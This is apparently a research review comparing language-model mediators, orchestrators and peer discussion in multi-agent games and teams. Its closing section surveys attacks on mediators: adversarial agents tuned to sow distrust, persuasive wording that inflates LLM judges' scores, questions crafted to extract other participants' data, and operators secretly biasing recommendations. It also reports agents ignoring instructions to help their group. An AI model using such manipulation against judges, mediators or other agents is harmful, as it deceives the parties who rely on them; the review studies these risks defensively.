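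Ng and Shen tested six other additions to talk:

| Addition to talk | Total utility |
|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 1,556 |
| **Freedom to change trading partners** | 1,352 |
| **An outside regulator that fines and suspends cheats** | 1,288 |
| **None** | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 1,105 |
| **Complaints to a judge** | 852 |
| **Paying to punish others** | 685 |

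Agents that could drop partners who cheated and find new ones achieved about two fifths of the gain from mediation, without anyone enforcing their trades. The regulator produced less utility than mediation but distributed it much more equally. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.07 under the regulator and 0.22 under mediation.

Contracts did best in CoopEval but worse than talk alone in the market, perhaps because they worked differently in the two settings. In CoopEval, a contract automatically adjusted everyone's payoffs once all the agents had signed. In the market, a pair of agents had to draw up, review and sign a contract for each deal, and either could break it by paying a penalty of 6. Agents created 4,817 contracts, but only 3,330 were signed and fell due, and agents broke 21% of those. Delegating a trade took one step and created no agreement that an agent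 could break.

### A mediator that proposes the trade

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied how much agents should know about each other's preferences. In their trading game, two agents exchange units of two resources, X and Y. Both can see who owns what, but they value the units differently. The researchers compared three levels of information: agents knew only their own values, also knew which resource the other preferred, or also knew the other's exact values.

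Suppose agent A has three units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one of X and three of Y. These are the values per unit, taken from the range used in the study:

| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 5 | 95 |
| **Agent B** | 55 | 45 |

The trade with the largest combined gain is three units of A's X for three units of B's Y. A gains 270 and B gains 30, for a total of 300. But B can do better by demanding three units of X for one unit of Y. A still gains 80, so it has reason to accept, while B's gain rises to 120 and the total falls to 200. B can spot this opportunity if it knows A's exact values, but if it knows only that A prefers Y, it can't tell whether A would accept.

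Ten models played 90 such markets by direct negotiation, with up to eight messages per market. The effect of exact values depended on the model. Here are the total gains of four of them, as a share of the maximum:

| | Agents know each other's preferred resource | Agents know exact values |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 72.1% | 85.6% |
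| **GPT-6 Luna** | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol agents behaved much as the example above suggests in the 30 markets where B had more room to make such demands. When an agent knew the other's preferred resource, it countered with an offer that was better for itself but worse for the total 0.63 times per negotiation on average. When it knew exact values, it did so 1.50 times. With exact values, B's gain, measured as a share of the maximum total, rose by 11.1 percentage points, while A's fell by 22.5.

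Erdogan and colleagues then used the same 30 markets to compare direct negotiation with mediation for four models. The mediator was a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the agents' total gains. It proposed a single trade, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. If either rejected it, there was no trade. This mediator is close to one that only recommends, but the agents couldn't change the trade, and it took effect automatically if both accepted.

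Direct negotiation produced higher gains than mediation when agents knew only their own values and when the available information was limited to preferred resources. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum, while all four models did worse in direct negotiation than they had with less information. But in the full set of 90 markets, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 agents achieved more than 97% of the maximum through direct negotiation when they knew each other's preferred resource, so even a perfect mediator could add little.

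### Information, enforcement and the mediator's aim

The three studies changed different things when they introduced a mediator:

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Ng and Shen | Erdogan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the mediator does** | Acts for delegators | Acts for delegators and guarantees delivery | Proposes one trade |
| **Compared with** | Neither talk nor mediator | Talk alone | Direct negotiation |
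| **Can agents also talk?** | No | Yes | No |
| **What binds the agents** | Delegating | Delegating by both sides | Accepting, with or without a mediator |
| **Who sets the mediator's aim** | The agents, by vote | The agents, by vote | The researchers |

Enforcement is the main explanation for CoopEval's results. The agents knew every payoff and wrote the mediator's rule, so the mediator had no information to add and no aim of its own. They could cooperate because the mediator was bound to defect if anyone stayed out. Enforcement also explains much of the gain in the market, but its share is harder to estimate there because the prompts differed and the results come from single runs.

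Enforcement can't explain the results of Erdogan and colleagues, because accepted trades took effect under both mediation and direct negotiation. Information clearly mattered, since the mediator's results were best when it had exact values, and its aim and the form of its proposal stayed the same while its information varied. Direct negotiation suffers less from a lack of information because agents can learn about each other as they talk. In six of the markets, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased the gains of GPT-5.1 agents by 30.6 percentage points when they knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew each other's exact values.

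A lack of information may not fully explain why the less informed mediator did worse. In these markets, each agent prefers the resource that the other has plenty of, so swapping equal quantities benefits both, and the best trade is always to swap everything that each has plenty of. A mediator could propose this trade if it knew which resource each agent preferred, even without knowing any exact values. If the less informed mediator knew these preferences, some of the shortfall must come from poor proposals or from agents rejecting good ones.

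The mediator's aim matters most when everyone has full information. Negotiating agents who know the exact values can find the best trade as easily as the mediator can, but each has a reason to push for a different one, while the mediator does not. However, the mediator also made a single offer that the agents could only accept or reject, in place of several rounds of bargaining. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that their design changes the aim, the prompt and the form of communication together. Researchers could separate these by letting a self-interested agent make the single offer, or by telling the negotiating agents to maximise total gains.

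Maximising total gains also does not determine how the agents share them. In the example above, the mediator's best proposal gives B 30, while B might get 120 by bargaining directly. B would accept the proposal if the alternative were no trade, as it was in the experiment. If B could negotiate directly instead, it might refuse to use the mediator. Agents in CoopEval and in the market did have a choice, so those studies are better evidence that self-interested agents will use a mediator voluntarily.

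The advantage of a well-informed mediator may also depend on how simple the trade is. With ten resources instead of two, exact values improved the results of direct negotiation for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1 agents rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. When there are more possible trades to search through, agents seem to gain more from detailed information than they lose through harder bargaining. Erdogan and colleagues tested the mediator only with two resources.

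### No test yet of a communication equilibrium

A communication equilibrium requires a mediator that collects private reports and makes recommendations that agents can ignore. None of these mediators did both. In CoopEval, agents had nothing to report, and in the trading game the researchers gave the mediator its information directly. As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested a communication equilibrium with language models.

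Several studies come close to this test. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 participants negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the conditions, a language model then interviewed each side privately and proposed a better deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The mediator collected private reports, but the negotiators were people, and it relied on its own judgement instead of a rule published in advance.

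*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests language-model agents that report how confident they are in their answers, under a public rule that determines how their reports affect their payoffs. The test can show whether agents report honestly, but not whether they would follow a mediator's recommendations, because they receive none.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the game in which a sender wants the receiver to choose a number somewhat higher than the true one. It measures whether language models reveal more than the most informative equilibrium of direct talk would allow. Adding a mediator to this benchmark would be a natural test, because Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues have already calculated the best mediator for every level of bias. If models tend to be more honest than the theory predicts, a mediator that deliberately adds noise could do more harm than good.

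A full test would need to record each agent's true type, the type it reports, the recommendation it receives and the action it takes, because an agent may gain only by both lying and disobeying. It would also need to compare mediation with direct talk among the same agents, in a game where the mediator should, in theory, do better. The conflict game that Casella and colleagues used with people meets these conditions, and researchers could run it with language models almost unchanged.

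## Central coordinators and peer discussion in teams with a shared goal

In a team with a shared goal, success depends on how well the agents pool information, catch mistakes and limit coordination overhead. An orchestrator can direct the work, or the agents can discuss it as equals.

### How each design works

An orchestrator works in a loop, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, describe roughly as follows:

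1. The orchestrator reads the user's request and breaks it into parts.
2. It chooses an agent for the next part and gives it the work.
3. The agent returns its result, and the orchestrator adds this to a running record of the task.
4. The orchestrator reads the whole record again, then either assigns more work or finishes the task.

In peer discussion, every agent follows the whole conversation. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which agents take turns. Each one reads the conversation so far, estimates the facts it can't see and works out a plan. It then either accepts the current proposal or explains what it would change. The discussion ends when the agents agree, or after six rounds.

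With an orchestrator, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents, because each agent receives one assignment and returns one result per round. In a discussion, each agent reads every other agent's messages, so the total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Over three rounds, ten agents exchange 60 messages with an orchestrator, while ten peers read 270 messages from each other. With 100 agents, the figures are 600 and 29,700.

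An orchestrator reduces the team's total reading because only one agent has to read everyone's results. Its load is no lighter than a peer's. With 100 agents, the orchestrator reads 100 results per round, while each agent in a peer discussion reads 99 messages.

### Which tasks suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these designs using nine models and six benchmarks, or sets of test tasks. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same, so adding agents left less computing for each. They also tested independent teams, in which a final step joins the agents' answers together without checking them. This table shows the share of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks:

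| | One agent | Independent team | Peer discussion | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| **Web research** | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| **Office tasks** | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| **Fixing software** | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| **Crafting in Minecraft** | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, a single agent solved 34% of the tasks, a team of independent agents 35%, and a team with an orchestrator 28%. Across all the benchmarks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

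Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent can read news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. Crafting tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another did the crafting, and a third checked an inventory that all of them could already see.

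Coordination also took more turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, compared with 26.1 for peer discussion and 27.7 for an orchestrator. A hybrid, in which agents talked both to an orchestrator and to each other, averaged 44.3 turns and solved slightly fewer tasks overall than either design alone.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that a team helps when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts when the agent solves more. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), is named for this finding. In 15 of 16 cases from two of the benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent, although each case used only 20 tasks.

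The statistical basis for the threshold is weaker than this suggests. The threshold depends on an estimated interaction between a single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. Some results also don't fit the threshold. Peer discussion helped on office tasks even though a single agent already solved 63% of them, and the orchestrator hurt on command-line tasks even though a single agent solved only 34%.

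### Where errors spread and where they stop

In an independent team, nobody catches a mistake before it reaches the final answer. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose four agents each do one part of a task, each makes a mistake 10% of the time, and any uncaught mistake spoils the result. Without checks, the result is wrong 34% of the time. If an orchestrator catches and corrects three quarters of the mistakes, the failure rate falls to just under 10%, about the same as for a single unchecked agent doing one part.

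Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in peer discussion and 4.4 with an orchestrator. These factors estimate, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed more than half the tasks, so no team could fail twice as often. The study's other measure, which does compare failure rates, gives a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

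Independent teams overlooked necessary information at a rate of 24%, compared with 11% in peer discussion and 8% with an orchestrator. But communication also created new errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. The rate of these errors was 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% in peer discussion and 12.4% in hybrids.

An orchestrator can also cause failures. Zhu and colleagues traced failures in four kinds of systems and found that the agents doing the work caused only 32.4% of them, while the orchestrator caused most of the rest. They argue that this is largely because the orchestrator becomes less certain which agent to call next as the running record grows. Models that reason at length did well on isolated tasks but often failed as orchestrators, because their reasoning left less room for the record.

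A team doesn't always do best with its strongest model at the centre. In Kim and colleagues' web research tasks, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong agents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak agents, for all three model families. The agents did most of the searching and reading, which may explain the difference.

Peers don't always correct each other's errors. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), larger models reach almost complete consensus in discussion and correct very few errors, while smaller ones stay more independent. Qi, Ma and colleagues point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) that a single invented fact can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to find. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tries to predict such cascades by measuring how each agent responds to errors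 and combining the results.

### When each agent knows only part of the facts

Wang and colleagues separated the cost of scattered information from the benefit of discussion. In their hardest setting, a leader and two workers divide ten tasks among themselves. Each agent sees its own resources and only some of the shared ones, and all three receive the same reward. The table shows the reward as a percentage of the maximum, counting any plan that exceeds the available resources as zero:

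| | Discussion, partial information | One model, full information | Discussion, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| **GLM-4.7** | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

In every case, discussion worked 5 to 34 points better when all the agents had full information. The agents therefore lost some information when sharing what they knew, although none had a reason to hide it.

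Discussion also helped when agents already had full information. Those that discussed the plan scored 4 to 21 points more than one model deciding alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chance to reflect and correct errors. But the single model decided in one round, and it might have gained as much from checking its own plan several times, which the study didn't test.

Two of the models in the table scored higher in discussion with partial information than alone with full information, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The advantage is clearer for some weaker models with access to a calculator and a program for solving such problems. With these tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 in discussion and 44.8 alone.

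### How much to leave to the agents

A team can also combine the two designs. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, varied how much a coordinator leaves to the agents below it. The extremes are a system in which an orchestrator handles the whole request and one in which the agents handle it among themselves, where each agent that receives it can solve it, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator divides the request into pieces and sends each piece to one system or the other with a chosen probability. All five agents ran on the same Qwen model.

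A setting between the orchestrator alone and the peers alone did best in five of six tests. On one set of graduate-level questions, the best setting scored 73%, compared with 56% for the orchestrator and 55% for the peers. The exception was a set of reasoning puzzles, where the peers alone scored 95% and the orchestrator 22%.

Peng and colleagues warn that mixing the two systems may not cause the gains. One of their settings supports this. The coordinator divided each request but sent almost every piece to the orchestrator, so the main changes were dividing the work and combining the answers. Accuracy rose from 22% to 75% on the puzzles and from 66% to 82% on a set of exam questions, but fell from 62% to 60% on competition mathematics. Much of the benefit on the puzzles and exam questions may therefore have come from dividing the work, regardless of which system then controlled it.

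### What held up in later tests

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, the strictest follow-up to Kim and colleagues' rule, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in customer service. They compared a single agent with a team running on the same model. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company's database, and an adviser on company policy. Another language model played the customer. The team could write at least five times as many tokens as a single agent typically did.

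The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 main combinations of model and type of service, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In two combinations, a single agent solved only about a third of the tasks, so the 45% rule predicted that a team would help, but the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

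This team's orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, and only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment with it. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against this design than against orchestrators in general.

Other studies also found that the drawbacks of extra agents often outweigh the benefits. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) found that one agent passed about as many tests as two while using up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test. Adding a third agent did not consistently improve results. In *CooperBench* (2026), coding agents that shared a workload did much worse than one agent doing all of it. The best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when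 paired, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*.

Designers also can't assume that agents will help each other just because helping has no downside for the helper. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents in such a setting to help their group. Many still didn't, and more capable models weren't reliably more helpful.

*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared systems of one to seven agents and found that adding agents improved accuracy only if the underlying model was capable enough. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate level of complexity, while costs rose roughly in proportion to the size of the system. The need for a capable model qualifies the finding that weaker models benefit most from teamwork. If both findings are right, teams help most when a model is good enough to coordinate but not yet good enough to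 do the task alone.

Most of these studies used small models or models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. However, Anthropic's game-building experiment suggests that newer models still have trouble when their work has to fit together.

### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, and their formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. They concluded that a fixed computing budget leaves too little for each agent in teams larger than three or four. But in their own tests with up to nine agents, one of the two models did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that software teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, although total use kept rising as teams grew.

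These limits depend on how much the agents read. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents without a leader shared findings through a common datastore, and their results kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the diminishing returns in earlier studies to agents reading without limit. If 100 agents each read only five messages per round, they would read 500 in total, compared with 9,900 if each read a message from every other agent. The system also coped well with failures, because no agent had to wait for another. When an agent stopped working, only the knowledge it hadn't shared was lost.

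In two studies of robots, central control scaled worse than less centralised designs. In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a central controller's success rate fell from 94% to 81% as the fleet grew to 16 robots, while a less centralised design fell from 93% to 88%. In *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (2026), a language model steering a flock issued the wrong number of commands more often as the flock grew. When the robots agreed on a direction among themselves, their average error fell from 2.79 degrees in a group of eight to 0.34 degrees in a group of 1,024. Both papers compare central control with the researchers' own designs, and the flock's communication system had special training that the central model lacked.

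### What carries over to mediators

None of these studies shows whether agents would be honest or obedient if they could gain by doing otherwise. Suppose an orchestrator gives a chore to whichever of two agents reports that it would need less effort, and the agents would actually need 2 and 5 units. Agents with a shared goal report truthfully, so the one that needs 2 units gets the chore. If each agent cared only about its own effort, both would exaggerate, and the orchestrator could no longer tell which was better suited.

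The results on error correction also depend on mistakes being accidental. An orchestrator can catch a mistake that contradicts something else in the record, but an agent that lies can choose a lie consistent with the record. A mediator would therefore probably catch a smaller share of lies than an orchestrator catches of honest mistakes.

The practical limits don't depend on incentives, so they do carry over to mediators. A language-model mediator has to read every report, so it can become overloaded, as an orchestrator can. A mediator that applies a fixed rule to short reports, like the computer in Casella and colleagues' experiment, largely avoids this problem.

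Short reports can leave out important facts, however. The revelation principle assumes that agents can report everything relevant that they know, but even agents with a shared goal struggle to do this. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, two GPT-5.1 agents planned a menu from incomplete descriptions of the guests' tastes. They scored 35 points lower than a single model that had both agents' descriptions. Self-interested agents would have the same difficulty, and might also have reasons to withhold information.

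Comparing reports can help a mediator too. Arieli and colleagues' scheme deters lying by penalising some mismatched reports, but it can also punish both senders when one makes an honest mistake. A mediator for language-model agents would need a rule that tolerates some mistakes without making lying worthwhile.

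## How a mediator can be manipulated or misused

A mediator can fail because someone attacks it, as well as through honest mistakes. The attacker may be an agent that uses the mediator, an outsider, or the mediator's own operator. These are the main points of attack, each with a partial remedy and the matching weakness of direct talk:

| Point of attack | Partial remedy | Matching weakness of direct talk |
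|---|---|---|
| **False reports** | Rules that make honesty pay | Agents can lie to each other too, often at no cost |
| **Influence over the rule** | Choosing the rule before agents learn their private information | Agents can push for terms that favour them |
| **Messages outside the mediator** | Records that agents can check | All coordination depends on such messages |
| **Persuasion or takeover** | Restricted inputs and outputs, confidential hardware | Each agent is open to the same attacks |
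| **A self-interested owner** | Rules the owner can't profitably break, audits | The platform that carries the messages may read or change them |

### False reports

Under an incentive-compatible rule, no agent gains by lying, disobeying or both if the others are honest and obedient. This guarantee can fail if the designer is wrong about what agents want or believe. In Myerson's repaired plan for a buyer and a seller, each trader thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is eager to trade. If an eager seller instead thinks the chance is 60%, it expects $36.67 from being honest and $40 from pretending not to be eager.

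Under some rules, an agent's best choice doesn't depend on what it believes about the others. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding its true value is best whatever the others do. Economists call a rule like this strategy-proof.

Even a strategy-proof rule may not stop agents from lying together. Suppose three bidders value an item at 90, 65 and 40. If all bid honestly, the first wins, pays the second-highest bid of 65 and gains 25. If the second agrees to bid nothing, the price falls to 40, and the two can share an extra 25. Direct talk makes this problem worse by giving bidders a way to arrange such deals.

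Agents may also fail to do what is best for them. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models. The item always went to the bidder that valued it most. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner always bid exactly its true value, 90. With the smaller Llama 3.1, the winner bid 90 only once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

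These errors didn't change who won, but they could in a closer auction. A bidder that offers 75 for an item worth 90 loses to a rival who bids 80, and one that offers 100 for it may have to pay 95. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that someone who checked only the winners would have seen no difference between the models. Replacing the model behind an agent could therefore change how honest its reports are without anyone noticing.

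In a test of two-agent bargaining, software that checked each message against the rules before passing it on made the results less variable but had little effect on average efficiency. Such software can reject a message that breaks a stated rule, but not a misleading argument in the correct format. Another test, in which three agents had to divide five tasks, produced one agreement in 24 attempts, partly because of problems with the test's design, so it provides little evidence about honesty.

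Another remedy is to ask for information only once it is less useful in bargaining. Yang and Nyarko note that adding a mediator doesn't by itself give rational negotiators a reason to disclose anything. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain will hide the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Their language model began its interviews only after the two sides had agreed on a price, when the seller could no longer use the deadline to raise it without the buyer's consent.

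Pairs adopted the model's proposal 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Yang and Nyarko also cite a procurement experiment in which suppliers could tell a buyer which project location suited it best. Bidders shared this information 42% of the time before the auction, while winners shared it 94% of the time afterwards. Agents still have some reason to lie, because their reports can affect how they divide any new gains.

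### Influence over the rule

An agent that can't profit from lying under a fair rule may try to get an unfair one adopted. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues and by Ng and Shen, agents chose the mediator's rule by voting. Copies of one model could dominate such a vote. Neither study tested this, and in the market the agents voted at the start, before any cheats had joined.

Sometimes one party, perhaps a platform, chooses the mediator's rule alone. *Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) analyses the case where this party has a stake in the outcome and already knows its private information when it chooses. The mediator only collects reports and makes recommendations, so if the rule looks suspicious, the other agents can ignore the recommendations and play as if there were no mediator.

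Koessler and Skreta prove that, given this threat, the possible outcomes are the communication equilibria in which the chooser, whatever its private information, gets at least what it would get in some equilibrium without communication. That equilibrium may depend on what the others believe about the chooser.

The rule that is best for the chooser on average may not meet this condition. Suppose a rule gives a platform 10 when demand is high and nothing when demand is low, while the platform could always get at least 2 without communication. If the two levels are equally likely, the rule is worth 5 on average, and the platform might commit to it before learning demand. But a platform that already knows demand is low would prefer no communication.

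The condition protects the chooser but not the other agents. At the loading bay, an agent can guarantee itself 2 by holding back, and its worst Nash equilibrium also gives it 2, so every correlated equilibrium meets the condition. The chooser could pick the one in which it always goes first, which gives it 7 and the other agent 2. The condition even allows the scheme with a total welfare of only 7.2.

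The agents can reduce this danger by agreeing on a rule before any of them knows its role or private information. Publishing the rule helps them judge it, but doesn't make it fair. Direct talk has no central rule to manipulate, but agents can still push for terms that favour them, as one agent did over the contest criteria in Anthropic's translation experiment.

### Messages outside the mediator

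Koessler and Skreta assume that agents can communicate only through the mediator. When agents have other channels, an attacker can turn the mediator's users against each other without attacking the mediator.

Ng and Shen tested this in their simulated market with a mediator. They replaced the simple cheats with attackers that ran on the same language model as the honest agents, and improved the attackers' instructions over six versions. The strongest version reduced the honest agents' total utility by 13.3%, from 1,556 in the run with simple cheats to 1,350. The market didn't collapse, and the average honest agent still made a net gain in every round.

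The strongest attackers sent messages that undermined trust between trading partners and made offers that wasted honest agents' time and goods. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Agents tended to dismiss accusations that they could check against the public record of trades, but they could not check claims about another agent's motives. The mediator could guarantee a trade only if both partners still wanted to make it.

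The size of the effect is uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and their clumsy first version raised the honest agents' utility by a similar amount. They also didn't test these attackers in a market where agents could only talk. So the experiment doesn't show that mediation withstands such attacks better than talk does, although mediation did better against simple cheats.

Several remedies seem worth testing. The market could limit how many offers an agent sends, and the mediator could suggest trading partners based on their delivery records, so that agents rely less on what others tell them. Closing all other channels would stop the attack completely, but it would also prevent agents from comparing their experiences with the mediator.

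### Persuading or taking over the mediator

A language model that reads free text can take in far more of what agents know than a fixed formula can, but it may also be swayed by how they word it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of mathematical solutions and found that persuasive wording often led them to give wrong solutions higher scores. Even GPT-4o, the most robust of them, raised its scores by up to 4.2%. Combining several persuasive techniques had a stronger effect.

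Filtering out obviously manipulative language might not help much. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 ways of writing misleading explanations for models that judge answers about images. The amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation had almost no relation to how badly it misled the judges. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that the framing of a request could sway every model it tested, though to different degrees.

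These studies tested judges and assistants, not mediators. But a mediator that reads each side's account also has to decide which claims to accept, so it probably has the same weakness.

Agents that negotiate directly can also be manipulated. Yang and Nyarko cite evidence that people can exploit language-model negotiators through persistence and adversarial prompts. They argue that such weaknesses matter less for a neutral intermediary, because it never bargains. They are right about the tendency to give in too easily, but an intermediary can still accept a false story, and its mistakes affect both sides. In their design, either side can limit the damage by using its veto to keep the original deal.

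A more direct defence is to restrict what a model can read and write. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a language model as a trusted third party. The participants agree in advance on the model, its prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must keep no memory of the data.

For example, two people may want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could allow the mediating model to read only two whole numbers and to answer only "first" or "second". Someone can do little to persuade the model with just a number, and its answer can reveal at most one bit of information. A mediator that must understand a contract or a list of preferences needs looser limits, which give less protection.

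Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of secure computation, which rest on mathematical proof. Their approach depends on how the model and its environment behave in practice. But it can handle loosely defined tasks that are far too complex for cryptographic methods.

An attacker might also take over the mediator and change what it does. At the loading bay, a hijacked mediator could tell both agents to press ahead, and neither would notice until they blocked each other. The attacker could also read every report. In a large group that uses direct talk with secret sharing, an attacker would have to hijack many agents to do the same, instead of one mediator.

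Confidential hardware makes a central mediator harder to take over. It encrypts and isolates the memory a program uses, so that even the computer's operator can't read or change it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that runs open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on such hardware. It works roughly like this:

1. Each participant sends its data in encrypted form, and only the protected program can decrypt it.
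2. The program computes digital fingerprints of the model, its instructions, the data and the answer.
3. The hardware signs these fingerprints, using a key that the operator can't access.
4. Each participant checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with what it agreed to.

One signature can cover many participants, and each can check its own part without learning what the others sent or received. This would suit a mediator that makes private recommendations. The method is also fairly efficient. In benchmarks that Duddu and He cite, confidential hardware adds less than 7% overhead to running a model, while fully cryptographic methods can take hundreds of seconds per token.

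Even when the computation is protected, the model can still reveal secrets in its answers. A participant might ask a question designed to make the model repeat or paraphrase another participant's data. Duddu and He therefore trained the model to resist such questions and added a monitor, also a language model, that flags suspicious answers for rewriting. They also made every answer take the same time to generate, because the length of an answer can reveal something about the data.

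Participants still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the system isn't designed to withstand attacks that extract secrets from physical traces of the hardware's activity. The signature shows which model, instructions and data produced an answer, but not whether the model judged well. If persuasive wording can mislead a model, running that model on secure hardware doesn't prevent it.

Fully verifying a mediator is practical mainly when its model is open, because participants need to know what they are checking. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can study an open model offline and prepare inputs that fool it.

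### A mediator that serves its owner

Many real mediators belong to firms with a stake in the outcome, although the theory usually assumes that a mediator has none. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an operator that promises to follow a rule but will break it if this is profitable and nobody can tell. The operator communicates with each participant privately, so it can cheat undetected if everything each participant sees could also have happened under the rule.

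In a second-price auction, a winner who bid $100 and has to pay $99 can't tell whether anyone else really bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. Similarly, a middleman that passes a seller's price on to a buyer can quote a higher price and keep the difference.

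Recommendations can also hide cheating. Under the best scheme for the loading bay, the mediator tells only the first agent to press ahead in 25% of games and only the second in another 25%. If the owner secretly changed these figures to 35% and 15% to favour the first agent, and both agents kept obeying, the first agent's average payoff would rise from 5.25 to 5.75 and the second's would fall to 4.75. No single recommendation would look wrong, but over 100 games the second agent would be told to press ahead only about 15 times. An honest mediator would give it 15 or fewer such recommendations only about 1% of the time.

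Verifiable randomness would prevent this. Before each game, the mediator and both agents publish commitments to random numbers. A commitment hides a number but prevents its sender from changing it later. The agents then reveal their numbers to the mediator, which uses the total of all three to draw its recommendations. After the agents have acted, all three parties publish their numbers so the agents can check the draw. As long as one of the three picks its number at random, the others can't bias the result.

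Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if its operator prefers following the rule to any safe way of cheating. They prove that, under standard assumptions, a revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can have at most two of these three properties:

| | Each bidder acts only once | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-price auction** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Second-price auction** | Yes | Yes | No |
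| **Ascending auction** | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the operator can't raise the price by misstating another bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The operator could invent rival bids to push the price up, but it would risk losing the last real bidder. That risk deters it from cheating even if it talks to each bidder separately by telephone.

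The result limits the revelation principle, which lets designers consider only mediators that collect every agent's private information at once. Such a mediator learns what it needs to cheat. If its operator isn't trustworthy, a mediator that asks in stages and learns less may be better. Cryptography can ease the trade-off, because bidders who commit to their bids and later reveal them to everyone can check the second-highest bid themselves.

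Audited code on confidential hardware could also show that the mediator calculated the price correctly, but the owner could still submit fake bids under a false name. Agents would therefore need a way to verify each other's identities. Direct talk provides another check, because a buyer and a seller who compare prices will soon discover if the mediator lied.

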